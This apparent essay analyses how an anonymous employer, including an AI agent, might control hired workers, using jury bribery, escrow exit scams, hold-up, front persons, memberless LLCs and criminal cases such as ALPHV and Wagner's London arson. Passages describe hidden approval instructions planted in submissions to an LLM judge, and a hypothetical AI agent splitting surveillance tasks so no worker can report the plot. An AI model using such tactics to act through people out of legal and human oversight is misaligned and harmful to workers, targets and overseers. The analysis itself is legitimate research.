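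Small juries are also cheap to bribe. Suppose a juror earns $5 for voting with the majority and loses $20 for voting against it. A worker who has done nothing could offer two of the three jurors $25 each, enough to cover both the lost fee and the penalty, and spend $50 to win $100. With 21 jurors he would have to bribe 11 of them, at a cost of $275, so bribery would no longer pay. But the jurors' fees would come to $105, more than the price of the job. Kleros allows appeals to larger juries, so the higher fees apply only to the minority of cases that are appealed.

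A conditional promise can cost the worker less than an outright bribe. Suppose he offers $30 to any juror who votes for him and ends up in the minority. If the others vote honestly, a juror gains $10 by voting for the worker and only $5 by voting honestly. If the others vote for the worker, the juror also does better by joining them. So all the jurors vote for the worker, and he owes nothing because none of them is in the minority. The jurors have to believe he would pay, so he can put the money into a self-executing contract.

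Language models could judge disputes over files for much less money than a human jury. Chainlink's *Agent Labor*, a hackathon prototype, is a job market where people or AI agents hire other AI agents. The employer locks payment in a program, and several computers each use a language model to check whether the submission meets the job's requirements. In the full design, at least two-thirds of them must return the same verdict before the worker can claim the payment. The prototype ran on a single computer, so it did not test whether the vote works. If every computer uses the same model, they are likely to make the same mistakes. A submission might also contain hidden instructions to approve it. The prototype's rules treat this as cheating and lower the worker's trust score, but only if the model detects the instructions.

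### Anonymous markets and exit scams

Darknet markets have had to solve these problems in practice. *Escrows are optics* cites Silk Road, the best known of them, as an example of trade that the law cannot protect, because a cheated buyer who went to the police would risk prison for a worse offence. Buyers on such markets typically rate sellers, and the operator holds each payment until the goods arrive and settles disputes.

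Ratings and escrow can partly replace each other. Established sellers on some markets have asked buyers to release payment before delivery, offering their ratings as security. These sellers get their money sooner, but they can also take many payments at once and vanish, like the employer that owed money to twenty workers.

Escrow moves this temptation from the seller to the operator, who can run an exit scam on a larger scale than most sellers could. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) describes darknet operators suddenly stealing the funds in escrow and closing the market, after which victims can rarely recover the money or find anyone to hold responsible.

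A market's operator can gain more by stealing the money in escrow than by staying in business. Suppose a market handles $100,000 of sales a day, takes a 5 percent commission and holds each payment for ten days. It earns $5,000 a day and has $1 million of users' money in escrow. An operator who cares only about money will steal it unless he expects the market to last more than 200 further days. A larger market is no safer, because its commission and the money it holds grow in proportion. The risk depends on how long the operator expects to stay in business, which police attention or a new competitor can change overnight. Users don't see that change and may keep paying in until the money is stolen.

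Holding payments for two days instead of ten would cut the required horizon from 200 days to 40. But a parcel may take a week to arrive, so the buyer would have to release the money before seeing the goods. An employer has the same problem when faults in the work take time to show, as with the unprimed window frames.

Some markets have instead required two of three keys to release the money, with the buyer, the seller and the operator holding one each. The buyer and seller can complete an ordinary sale without the operator, who cannot take the money alone. If they disagree, the operator decides who gets it and can still sell that decision to whichever side offers more.

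## What if the worker holds something the employer needs?

Escrow can protect a payment, but many jobs also leave the worker holding something of the employer's, such as a machine in his garage or the password to its online shop. He can then refuse to hand it over unless the employer gives him better terms, a problem economists call hold-up.

### An asset that never gets built

Suppose an employer plans to pay a mechanic $500, covering parts and labour, to build a custom machine and keep it in his garage. The machine will be worth $1,000 to the employer. The mechanic has no use for it but could sell it to a local workshop for $100.

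Once the machine exists, the employer cannot get its $500 back and the mechanic can name a new price. If they never agree, he keeps a machine worth $100 to him and the employer has nothing. An agreement makes them $900 better off together. If they split this gain equally, the employer pays the mechanic another $550 for a machine worth $1,000 to it. That leaves the employer with $450, which is $50 less than it spent at the start. An employer that expects this never orders the machine, and the $500 of value it would have created is lost.

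With equal bargaining, the employer would order the machine only if it were worth more than $1,100. Agreeing on a price in advance doesn't help if the mechanic can ignore the agreement later.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, showed that either side can exploit the other's dependence. In their example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The next best customer nearby would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim hard times and cut the payment almost to $3,500, because the owner could do no better elsewhere. Klein and colleagues call the $2,000 difference an appropriable quasi-rent. The press owner can also pressure the publisher, for example by claiming a breakdown when tomorrow's newspaper is due.

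Courts do not fully prevent this, even when the contract is clear. Klein and colleagues point out that a press owner who threatens to remove the press illegally can do a lot of damage before a judge stops him. They suggest that this is why newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who could wait or print elsewhere, generally did not.

### Ownership

Newspapers that bought their presses were using the standard solution to hold-up. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), Hart's Nobel lecture, explains the theory of ownership that he and Sanford Grossman published in 1986. No contract covers everything that might happen, so someone must have the right to decide whatever it leaves out. Grossman and Hart called this the residual control right and argued that owning an asset means holding this right over it.

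Hart's example is a power plant built beside a coal mine. Ten years later the plant needs coal with less ash, which the contract didn't cover, and the mine's owner demands a high price for switching. If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the start, he could order the mine's manager to dig the cleaner coal and replace her if she refused. A drawback of ownership is that a manager who needs her employer's permission to try a new idea, and may not benefit from it, has less reason to think of one.

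The right to recover property is valuable even if courts are slow and unreliable. Suppose the employer could sue for its machine at a cost of $200 and had a 90% chance of winning. Going to court would be worth $700 to the employer and $10 to the mechanic. If they settle instead and split the saving equally, the employer ends up with $845, enough to justify spending $500.

This solution is of little use to an anonymous employer. Registers of land, vehicles and companies require a name. A hidden human employer may still legally own the machine, but he has to reveal himself to get it back. An AI system without legal personality cannot own it.

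The employer could build in a remote lock, so the machine runs only with a daily code. The lock gives the employer some control without a register or a court, but it only stops the mechanic from using or selling the machine. If the value of his alternative falls from $100 to nothing, equal bargaining gives each side $500, and the employer just recovers its cost.

Hart describes another solution for cases where a contract can specify the investment. The side that will later have more bargaining power pays for it in advance. The mechanic expects to end up with $550, so he could pay $300 towards the machine, leaving each side $250 better off. He would need $300 and a reason to believe the employer would spend it on the machine, so this solution has the same two weaknesses as a bond.

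Owning a machine is not enough if only one mechanic can make it work, because an employer cannot also buy a worker's skill or memory. Hart notes that buying a mine achieves little if only its manager can run it, since the manager can then demand a huge rise.

### What ends up in workers' hands

An employer with no legal identity or physical presence has to leave a good deal with the people it hires.

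| What the worker holds | How he can use it against the employer | How the employer can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Premises leased in his name | Change the locks or end the lease | Rent by the day, or have a second site |
| Accounts opened with his identity papers | Reset the password and take the balance | Move money out often |
| Equipment | Sell it or refuse to return it | Use tools that workers already own |
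| Data | Copy it and sell it, perhaps back to the employer | Give each worker only part of it |
| Knowledge of the employer's purpose | Demand money, or tell the authorities | Give each worker a task that reveals little |

These precautions cost money, just as Hart's power plant might pay more for transport in order to locate between several mines. Suppose the employer in the machine example could get the same work done with ordinary rented tools for $700. It would keep $300, which is less than the $500 it would keep if it could trust the mechanic, but better than nothing.

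Dividing an asset between workers can make hold-up worse. If two mechanics each have half of the machine and neither half works alone, either can block the project. Suppose each half would fetch $50 elsewhere. An agreement between all three is still worth $900 more than no agreement, but splitting that gain equally now leaves the employer with only $300. The employer does better to divide work into pieces that are useful separately, or to have a spare for each piece.

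### Knowledge of the employer's purpose

Unlike a machine that a mechanic hands over, a secret stays with the worker after the employer pays for his silence. If the employer pays him $1,000, he can ask for another $1,000 next month, so a single large payment is a poor way to keep him quiet. Regular payments that stop if the secret gets out work better, for the same reason that a good wage discourages shirking. If he could get $10,000 by talking and expects 20 more monthly payments, each has to be at least $500 more than he could earn elsewhere.

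The authorities sometimes offer far more than $10,000. They have offered up to $11 million for an alleged accomplice in ransomware attacks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ukrainian ransomware hacker sentenced, $11 million reward offered for co-conspirator*). Even a 1 percent chance of $11 million is worth $110,000 to a worker who doesn't mind risk. But rewards this large are for a few notorious suspects, and a worker who took part in the crime may be afraid to claim one. A worker who did nothing knowingly wrong can go to the police more safely, and may do so without any reward.

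The risk of being reported rises with the number of people who know. If each of 20 workers independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting the employer, the chance that at least one does is about 33 percent. With 50 workers, it is about 64 percent.

The employer can reduce this risk by telling workers less. JURIST describes a hypothetical AI agent that uses paid workers to learn someone's daily routine. One notes when the target leaves a building, another photographs an address he visits, and a third records which car is outside at night. None of them knows about the plot, so none can report it. But a worker who doesn't know the purpose of his task also can't tell when circumstances have made it pointless, so the employer has to give more exact instructions and check more of the results.

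Ordinary employers have this problem too. The Hacker News' *Ransomware Negotiator Gets 70 Months in Prison for Aiding BlackCat Attacks* (2026) reports the case of Angelo Martino, who negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of their victims. He secretly told one gang how much five of his clients were insured for and how they planned to negotiate, and took a share of the ransoms. His clients had contracts and knew his name, which did not prevent the betrayal but helped afterwards in ways an anonymous employer could not expect. He went to prison, the authorities seized $10 million of his assets, and a court was due to set the compensation he must pay.

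### The ALPHV dispute

The gang that Martino helped, known as ALPHV or BlackCat, was a kind of anonymous employer. Freelancers called affiliates chose the targets and broke in, and the gang supplied them with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Help Net Security's *Two cybersecurity pros get prison time for helping ransomware gang* (2026) reports that Martino and two others carried out attacks themselves under an agreement that gave the operators 20 percent of any ransom.

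In 2024 ALPHV's operators fell out with an affiliate over an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States. Andrew Witty, the head of its owner, UnitedHealth, told the Senate in written testimony that criminals got in on 12 February with stolen login details, copied data, and encrypted the systems nine days later (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024). He also wrote that he had made the decision to pay a ransom, and at the hearing he confirmed that it was $22 million (The Record, *UnitedHealth CEO confirms company paid $22 million ransom in heated Senate hearing*). Krebs on Security (2024) reports that about that much reached a cryptocurrency address linked to ALPHV on 1 March.

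Two days later someone calling himself Notchy claimed on a Russian-language criminal forum to be the affiliate behind the attack. He said that ALPHV had taken the whole ransom, suspended his account and kept putting him off. He also claimed that he still had four terabytes of stolen data. At the usual commission of 60 to 90 percent, his share would have been between $13 million and $20 million.

An ALPHV representative replied that the group had told the affiliate to wait. The representative blamed the American authorities for the group's troubles and announced that it was closing. The group's website then displayed an FBI seizure notice. Several researchers told Krebs on Security that the notice looked like a copy of one from an earlier raid, and one of them, Fabian Wosar, called the closure an exit scam. This inference is well supported, but neither the copied notice nor the payment proves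 what ALPHV had agreed with Notchy. CyberScoop's *ALPHV steps up laundering of Change Healthcare ransom payments* reports that wallets associated with the group were still moving money later in March.

In April a second group, RansomHub, demanded another payment from the company and claimed that it had the data and ALPHV did not. According to a letter from the Senate HELP Committee (2024), RansomHub published several files containing patients' personal information on 15 April. ADA News' *UnitedHealth confirms patient data compromised in Change Healthcare cyberattack* reports UnitedHealth's more cautious account that 22 screenshots, allegedly of stolen files, stayed on the dark web for about a week.

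Somebody other than ALPHV therefore seems to have had at least some of the data. It is less clear whether the data came from Notchy. BenefitsPRO's *Change Healthcare's stolen 'private' patient data leaked by ransomware group* (2024) reports that RansomHub claimed a connection with the unpaid affiliate. It also quotes a security researcher who thought that lies by the criminals or a separate break-in could explain the second demand. *Data allegedly from Change Healthcare ransomware attack raises more questions than answers* (2024) also leaves open how RansomHub got the files.

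If Notchy's account is true, holding the data did him little good against ALPHV. Hold-up works only while the employer needs what the worker has. Before the ransom arrived, ALPHV needed the stolen data to make Change Healthcare pay. Afterwards it had the money and was about to close, so it had no reason to buy the data back or protect its reputation for deleting stolen data. The data remained a threat to Change Healthcare, which had paid for a promise of deletion that ALPHV may not have been able to keep.

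The timing also fits the theory of relational contracts, in which an employer that expects to close soon has less reason to keep its promises. The FBI had seized several ALPHV websites in December 2023 and released a tool that saved victims about $99 million in ransoms, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple US Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. ALPHV responded by raising commissions to as much as 90 percent, but a single payment of $22 million made it unusually tempting not to pay them.

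### Who is bound when an AI system hires

An employer that wants its machine back, or a worker who wants his wages, needs someone to sue. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) sets out the American rules for agents, people who make contracts on behalf of others. If an agent has authority and names his principal, the contract is between the principal and the other party. If he conceals that he is acting for anyone, the other party can hold him to the contract. If he claims authority he does not have, the other party can sue him for its losses.

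The last two rules protect people because a human agent can pay damages. Riedl and Desai stress that software cannot pay them, so a worker deceived by an AI system has to look for a person behind the system.

The law generally treats the system as that person's tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, recognises contracts made by automated systems even if nobody reviewed what the systems did. UNCITRAL's model law takes a similar approach. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information about fares from its website chatbot, rejecting the idea that the chatbot was responsible for itself. So if an AI system hires someone for its user, the contract will usually bind the user.

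This is harder to apply when different companies built the system, opened the account and ran the job site. JURIST points out that RentAHuman's wording, in which agents "hire" and "manage" workers, doesn't make clear who has agreed to pay them. Whoever is responsible for the system may also take on new duties because of how it manages people. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company tightly controlled their work. A similar claim is more likely if an AI gives workers very detailed instructions to prevent shirking.

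Payment by card makes it easier to find somebody responsible, because a bank has checked the cardholder's identity. However, Riedl and Desai note that a user can often have the bank reverse a purchase if his AI agent exceeded its authority. If wages could be reversed in the same way, a worker could do the job, be paid and then lose the money because the agent had exceeded instructions the worker never saw.

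A hidden human employer can usually enforce a contract made on his behalf, but he must come forward to do so, which exposes him to claims in return. An AI acting on no one's behalf can't do this, because there is no one for the court to bind. To get the benefits of a contract or of ownership, it would have to act through an existing legal person or become one.

### Front persons

A front person signs, owns or appears in public for an employer that cannot. They can lease a workshop, open a bank account and sue a mechanic who keeps a machine. Using one is the simplest solution for an employer whose only problem is that it has no name. Andon Labs, which has tested AI systems as managers of real businesses, took on this role openly by signing a shop's lease and employing its staff.

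The front person is another worker a hidden employer has to control, and he holds more than the mechanic did. If the front person owns the machine on paper, the mechanic has to return it, but the front person can then demand $550 for it himself. He also knows more about the employer than most workers do, and he will want to be paid for the risk of being the first person the police or an unpaid worker will find.

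The law places strict duties on someone in his position. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a person sent to buy goods for $10,000 finds them for $9,000 and keeps the difference. This breaches his duty of loyalty, because any gain belongs to the person he acts for. But a worker has little to fear from a principal that cannot go to court.

The employer could divide the role to limit what any one person could steal, with one person holding the lease and another the bank account. It would then have to pay two people, either of whom could report it. A front with a valuable reputation, such as an established law firm, is less likely to steal but more likely to insist on knowing its client's identity.

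### Companies without members

A company can own property and sue in its own name, so an employer might try to replace the front person with a company that no human controls. According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described in 1986 how such a company might arise. In his story, a corporation replaces its staff with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back all its own shares, and outsiders notice hardly any difference.

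The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a quicker method in articles published in 2014 and 2015. It uses the limited liability company, or LLC, an American type of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules.

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. He adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
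3. He resigns, leaving a company with no members and the software in control.

The model statute that Bayern relied on dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that the founder can remove this rule in the operating agreement, because the statute does not list it among the rules that founders must keep. Two companies can also avoid the rule by owning each other, so that neither is ever without a member.

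Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer doubt that courts would accept this reading, since the legislators who passed these laws did not mean to create companies that outlive their last owner. The law professor Lynn LoPucki took the possibility more seriously in 2018 and considered it dangerous, partly because states compete to attract companies and may be slow to forbid such arrangements. They disagree mainly about how a judge would read the statutes, and a legislature could settle the question by making the 90-day rule compulsory.

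Even if Bayern is right, the company would still need people. American states require it to name someone who can receive legal papers. Banks ask who controls an account, and a company generally needs a lawyer to appear in court. Someone also has to run the computer on which the software makes its decisions, and anyone who can alter the software controls the company. That person has much the same power as a front person, though his name isn't on the documents.

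The company would also give the worker something to sue. A worker who was not paid could seek a judgment against the company's property and demand records showing how it made decisions. This would make the company's promises more believable, but the anonymous employer would lose much of the secrecy it wants.

### Contract rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose a more direct solution, letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages themselves. They worry mainly about conflict between humans and very capable AI systems with different goals. In their model, each side fears that the other will try to disable it, so each does better by striking first, although both would be better off with peace. These rights would let the two sides make many small, mutually profitable deals, and the prospect of more would give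 both a reason to keep the peace.

They argue that contract rights are useful only alongside the right to own property and the right to sue. An AI that could make contracts but not own anything could not keep what it earned, and an AI that could not sue for theft would soon lose its earnings.

These rights would remove much of the hold-up problem. An AI employer could own the machine and recover it from the mechanic, and the mechanic could sue the AI for his wages. But the right to sue would do little for the mechanic if the AI had no property that a court could find. An AI that could copy itself or move its money could leave an empty account behind, much as an employer can abandon a pseudonym with a bad reputation. Courts would probably need a register linking each system to its assets and past dealings, so an AI that used its rights would no longer be anonymous.

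Salib and Goldstein's case that such rights would make people safer depends on both sides gaining more from future trade than from conflict. A critic can reply that trade would also make the AI richer, and that a system with enough money and loyal workers might no longer need peace. The proposal would also need legislation, and several American states are instead ruling out legal personality for AI.

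### Can a blockchain prevent hold-up?

Richard Holden and Anup Malani argue in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (2021) that the parties can protect themselves by making renegotiation very expensive. Ordinary contracts do this poorly, partly because courts dislike harsh penalties and partly because the two sides can agree to drop them. A self-executing contract can hold a deposit and impose the penalty without a court.

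In the machine example, suppose the mechanic agrees to deliver for a further $150 and deposits $400, which the program will pass to the employer if he fails to deliver. Holding out for $550 would have gained him an extra $400, and losing the deposit would cancel that gain. The employer spends $650 in all on a machine worth $1,000, and both sides are better off than if nobody had built it.

But the mechanic needs $400 to start with, and the oracle problem remains, because somebody has to tell the program whether the machine arrived.

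Holden and Malani also discuss mechanisms that get the two sides to reveal what they both know. Suppose the machine is worth $1,000 to the employer if it is good and $200 if it is faulty, and the price depends on which it is. The employer reports that it is faulty. If the mechanic challenges this, the employer pays a large fine and receives an offer to buy the machine for $600. Only an employer that knew the machine was good would accept, so accepting shows that the employer lied, and the mechanic receives the fine. If the employer refuses, the mechanic pays a fine for a false challenge. In theory, neither side gains by lying, and no outsider has to inspect the machine.

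Holden himself, with Philippe Aghion and others, showed in 2012 that honest reporting under this mechanism can break down if each side is even slightly unsure what the other knows. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening found that people often retaliated against justified challenges, which made others reluctant to challenge lies. They designed a version that worked better, but it still only settles the price, so a mechanic who has agreed to sell the machine can refuse to hand it over.

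Holden and Malani's argument is strongest when the program can hold the asset itself. An employer could keep cryptocurrency in a program that releases a fixed amount each day, so no worker ever has the whole sum. That covers very little of what workers usually hold. A program cannot take back the keys to a workshop, and no penalty will make a worker forget what he knows. He might lose a deposit for talking, but only if someone can show that he was the source, and an $11 million reward would more than make up for the loss.

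## How have human employers outside the law controlled the people they hire?

Illegal businesses cannot take their workers to court either, yet some have controlled them for decades. Most relied on things an anonymous employer lacks, such as relatives, a feared reputation or someone who could threaten a worker in person.

Peter Reuter's *Disorganized Crime* (1983), a study of illegal betting and moneylending in New York, argued that the lack of courts keeps such businesses small. A bookmaker's employees are best placed to inform on him, so he hires few of them and tells them little. He also finds it hard to borrow money and expand, because he has no accounts that an outsider could trust.

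### Violence

The threat of violence works like a hostage that the worker loses if the job fails. If he would pay $40 to avoid the punishment, a $60 bonus for success is again enough to make him put in the effort, and his expected pay in the base example falls from $80 to $48.

The employer saves $32 a job but has to punish someone in two jobs out of ten, so it comes out ahead only if each punishment costs it less than $160. Since every worker now makes the effort, everyone it punishes did what it asked and was unlucky.

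Violence also attracts the police and invites revenge. Thompson (2022) notes that La Cosa Nostra, the American Mafia, is not as uniformly impulsive and violent as one might expect of a criminal organisation. In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta argued that people with a reputation for violence have much less need to use it, because those who believe a threat will usually comply. This kind of reputation only helps if the people being threatened know who is threatening them.

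An employer that knows a worker's address can threaten him from another country. But it needs somebody nearby to carry out the threat, and it has to control that person too.

### Family and shared guilt

Relatives are easier to trust than strangers partly because they are easier to punish. A man who steals from his cousin's business may lose his family as well as his job, and the cousin knows where to find him.

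*Cooperation in criminal organizations* (Campana and Varese, 2013) treats both family ties and shared knowledge of violence as "hostages" that discourage betrayal. An article from Canada's national police, the RCMP, explains that someone who has committed a violent crime is less likely to betray people who could report him for it.

To test this, Campana and Varese used Italian police transcripts of phone calls within two groups, a clan of the Camorra (the Naples mafia) and a Russian mafia group that had moved to Rome. Washington Monthly's *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (2013) quotes their finding that people who had shared information about violent acts were in contact more often. This effect was stronger than that of kinship in both groups, even though many Camorra clan members were related.

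This shows that shared secrets and cooperation go together, but it is weaker evidence that the secrets cause the cooperation. People who already work closely together have more reason to phone each other and more chances to discuss violence.

Shared guilt works best when each side can incriminate the other. In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), Gambetta describes criminals who give each other compromising information so that neither can safely betray the other. An anonymous employer can hold evidence against a worker who has little to use in return, which leaves the worker open to blackmail and without a matching assurance that the employer will treat him fairly.

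### Reputation and belief

Cybercriminals rely heavily on the records and dispute procedures of online forums, and many know their partners only by nicknames. In *Industry of Anonymity* (2018), based on interviews with police, security specialists and former offenders, the sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus found that many also work with people they know offline. Forums are useful for buying and selling, but members of a group that has to run an operation together for months often prefer to have met in person.

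Shared belief can also reduce cheating. A worker who wants the job to succeed for his own reasons needs less pay and less watching. Beliefs spread easily over the internet, but anyone can claim to hold them.

| Method | What it usually depends on | How well it works at a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Someone who can reach the worker | A threat may work, but carrying it out needs a local person |
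| Kinship | A family, or marriage into one | Poorly for an employer that has no relatives |
| Shared guilt | Knowledge of each other's crimes | Only in one direction if the employer stays hidden |
| Local reputation | A name that people recognise | Only through a pseudonym with a long record |
| Belief | A cause the worker cares about | Well, if the employer can tell real belief from pretence |

### Receipts and secrecy

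Ordinary supervision is risky for an employer hiding from the police. In *The terrorist's dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro examines whether the tools terrorist groups use to control their members create weaknesses that governments can exploit. His earlier chapter, *Terrorist Organizations’ Vulnerabilities and Inefficiencies*, applies principal-agent theory to the middlemen who raise a group's money and pass it on.

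Shared belief often fails to keep these middlemen honest, and Shapiro gives two reasons. The most committed members volunteer for dangerous missions, so those who survive to become managers tend to care more about money. Handling money is also safer than fighting, so it suits people with less commitment. Of 33 financiers and logistics workers in a network of al-Qaeda and related groups who died or were arrested between 2001 and 2003, only one was killed. About 40 percent of captured local leaders received a death sentence or life in prison, compared with 8 percent of support staff.

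In one of Shapiro's examples, a leader sends a middleman $100, meaning him to keep $10 as pay and spend $90 on operations. The leader can't judge exactly what $90 should achieve, so the middleman can spend as little as $70 without arousing suspicion and pocket the other $20. A rich group may put up with this. *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2007) uses a similar model to explain why operatives are often short of money when their organisations seem to have plenty.

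A poorer group has more reason to demand receipts, send money in smaller amounts or pay only after it sees results. But each of these requires more messages, and any message may lead investigators to the group. Encouraging members to marry into each other's families gives them more to lose by cheating, but it also means that one arrest can expose many people. Of the six remedies Shapiro considers, only screening recruits for belief poses no clear security risk, but it leaves fewer people to choose from because people skilled at moving money covertly are rarely ideological purists.

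Suppose monthly accounts would cut a middleman's theft by $150 a month, but each set has a 1 percent chance of leading the police to the group. Demanding the accounts is worthwhile only if discovery would cost the group less than $15,000. A group whose leaders would go to prison would lose far more than that, so it would do better to tolerate the theft.

Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, demanded accounts. In February 1999 he e-mailed a cell in Yemen to complain about a spending report that gave no dates. The cell had received $22,301, and he believed hardly any of it had helped their activities. Salaries had taken $10,085, although he and his colleagues had been on half pay for five months. The cell had lent out $2,190 despite his orders to refer loan requests to him, and had spent $1,573 on a guesthouse for one man who didn't need it.

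The e-mail gives only Zawahiri's side, and some of the spending may have been honest. The recipient responded to his complaint by leaving the network, so Zawahiri did not recover the money. The e-mail also left a detailed record of the group's finances, which outsiders can now quote.

Punishment can harm a secret organisation even more. Jamal al-Fadl stole from al-Qaeda, fled when the group found out, and asked the American government for protection. He later testified at the trial over the bombings of American embassies in Africa.

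Governments can make such quarrels more likely. Shapiro suggests that when they freeze a group's funds, they should not announce it. The middleman then has to explain where the money went, and his leaders may conclude that he stole it.

### Parcel forwarders

Some employers outside the law avoid long relationships. They hire strangers online, get a few weeks' work from them and then replace them.

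In *Drops for Stuff*, Hao, Borgolte and colleagues (2015) studied websites that recruited people to forward parcels from home. The websites looked like ordinary shipping companies, but the parcels contained goods bought with stolen card details. The websites' operators rented the forwarders to the thieves who bought the goods, and most of these thieves were abroad. American federal and postal investigators helped the researchers obtain records from seven of the websites, covering various periods between 2010 and 2015. The busiest website used 881 forwarders to handle 5,996 parcels for 108 thieves in nine months.

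One website promised its forwarders $2,500 a month. Its operator usually stopped using them after about 30 days, shortly before their first pay was due. One man asked when he would be paid on his second day and again on day 30, when the operator told him the money would arrive by the end of Monday. On day 35 the operator told him to send all his remaining parcels first. He asked once more on day 36 and got no answer. Forwarders could contact the operator only through the website, so the operator could cut off contact by deleting a forwarder's account.

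Hao and colleagues found several similar complaints and no message showing that any forwarder had been paid. Theory predicts this of an employer that never intends to pay, since promising a high wage costs it nothing and attracts more applicants.

The operator probably could not have afforded the wage at that volume of work. Hao and colleagues' estimates for this website imply that an average parcel was worth about $940. The operator charged the thieves up to half of a parcel's value, and an average forwarder handled five parcels, so the operator would have earned at most about $2,350 from an average forwarder's work.

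The operators treated the thieves much better than the forwarders. If a forwarder stole a parcel, the operators forwarded the thief's next one free or paid him up to 15 percent of the value of the lost goods. They paid nothing if the police intercepted it. The difference makes sense because the thieves were repeat customers who could take their business to a competitor. On the busiest website, they sent an average of 55 parcels each. Operators would lose future income if a thief left, but they could replace a forwarder with another applicant.

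The forwarders could have stolen the goods, which were often worth hundreds of dollars. The operators, who concealed their own identities, had some protection because applicants had to upload copies of identity documents. If a forwarder proved unreliable, an operator could pass his details to the thieves, who might use them for other frauds. Some websites also required photographs of the goods, and delivery firms' tracking numbers provided a record that the forwarder did not control.

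The seven websites that investigators had information on may not be typical, and only one provided every kind of record. The 30-day pattern comes mainly from that website. On two websites, most parcels had no forwarder listed, possibly because the operators had deleted the forwarders' accounts. The messages contain no proof of payment, but some people may still have been paid.

Hao and colleagues' estimate that such scams earned $1.8 billion a year is especially uncertain. They calculated the total number of victims from the overlap between two websites, which was three cardholders, and an overlap of six would have halved the estimate.

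Many forwarders also thought they had joined a real company, unlike workers who know their employer is hiding. The study is therefore better evidence of how easily an employer can fake an identity than of who would work for an openly anonymous one.

### The Leyton warehouse fire

In recent years, Russian intelligence services and groups linked to them have recruited people in Europe for surveillance, vandalism and arson, often through messaging apps. One of the best-documented cases is a fire in March 2024 at a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held aid and satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. According to the sentencing remarks in the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), the employer was the Wagner Group, a mercenary organisation that the Russian leadership had taken control of.

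A Telegram account called Privet Bot gave the job to Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer. Earl passed it to Jake Reeves, whom he knew online. Reeves recruited Nii Mensah, a friend from college, and Mensah brought in two more men. The employer hired a stranger, but the people who went to the warehouse came together through people they knew. Only Earl knew at the time whom they were working for.

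Accounts of the pay differ. Mensah told a probation officer that Reeves had offered him £20,000, though the court found no evidence that he received it. Reeves said he himself was to get £8,000. But the BBC's *Why small-time criminals burned a London warehouse for Russia's mercenary group Wagner* quotes a message in which Earl valued the warehouse job at £1,000. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency.

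About half an hour after the fire started, the man British authorities identify as Earl's handler messaged him "Excellent", according to Newsday (2025). But the Privet Bot account later complained that Earl had acted without approval and that the fire should have done more damage, and told him, "Now it will be impossible to pay for this arson."

The complaint may have been sincere, since the judge called the attack clumsy and one of the men had dropped a knife with his DNA on it. But the employer would also have had a reason to complain about good work, because a complaint let it keep some or all of the fee. Earl could not tell whether the complaint was sincere, because he had only the employer's word about what it had wanted.

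The employer, Privet Bot, then tightened its control by insisting that it approve the time and place of the next fire in advance. Earl told a contact that he would earn no more than 25 percent of the fee for a second target, a wine shop in Mayfair, if it was only partly destroyed. This was a bonus for results, which the employer again judged.

According to the BBC, the men Earl had hired were furious about not being paid, yet they were soon discussing further work for him. They may still have hoped to get the money they were owed. Reeves said he went along with the Mayfair plan for this reason, and the judge accepted that he might have. Unpaid wages can tie a worker to an employer like a bond, as long as he thinks he might recover them.

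Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire, before anyone attacked the wine shop. By August they had also arrested Reeves and the three men who went to the warehouse. All five were convicted, and the driver was acquitted. Earl received 23 years, including six on licence and some time for drug offences. The three hired men received between eight and ten years each. The judge pointed out that the plot had not exposed any Russian national to capture.

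### An employer called El Money

In a later case, the employer seems to have been even harder to identify. In May 2025, fires damaged a car and two homes in north London linked to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer. A jury convicted Roman Lavrynovych and Stanislav Carpiuc of conspiracy, according to the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026). The Crown Prosecution Service's *Two men convicted of arson attacks on north London properties* (2026) reports that the jury acquitted a third man.

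Lavrynovych said his instructions came from a Russian speaker who called himself El Money. Kyiv Post reports that the head of London's counter-terrorism police said there was no evidence that El Money was a "state threat". The case should therefore not be counted as Russian sabotage.

Vibe 107.6's *Sir Keir Starmer arson trial hears Ukrainian did a bad job* reports Lavrynovych's testimony that he first refused an offer of £3,000 in cryptocurrency to burn the car. He said El Money then told him that he had better do it, because El Money knew where he lived and refusing might be dangerous. After the fire, El Money told him he "did a bad job". Melley and Burrows report for the Associated Press that the court heard Lavrynovych never received any money for the three fires.

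If this account is true, a threat sent by message was enough to turn a refusal into agreement, even though the employer was absent. But Lavrynovych had an obvious reason to claim he was forced, and the jury convicted him anyway. The complaint about bad work followed by no payment resembles what happened in Leyton, but two cases are too few to show a deliberate policy.

### How many succeed and how many get caught

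The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC compile a dataset of Russian cases. The 2026 update, *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus*, lists 151 incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, about three a month, and 172 people involved in them.

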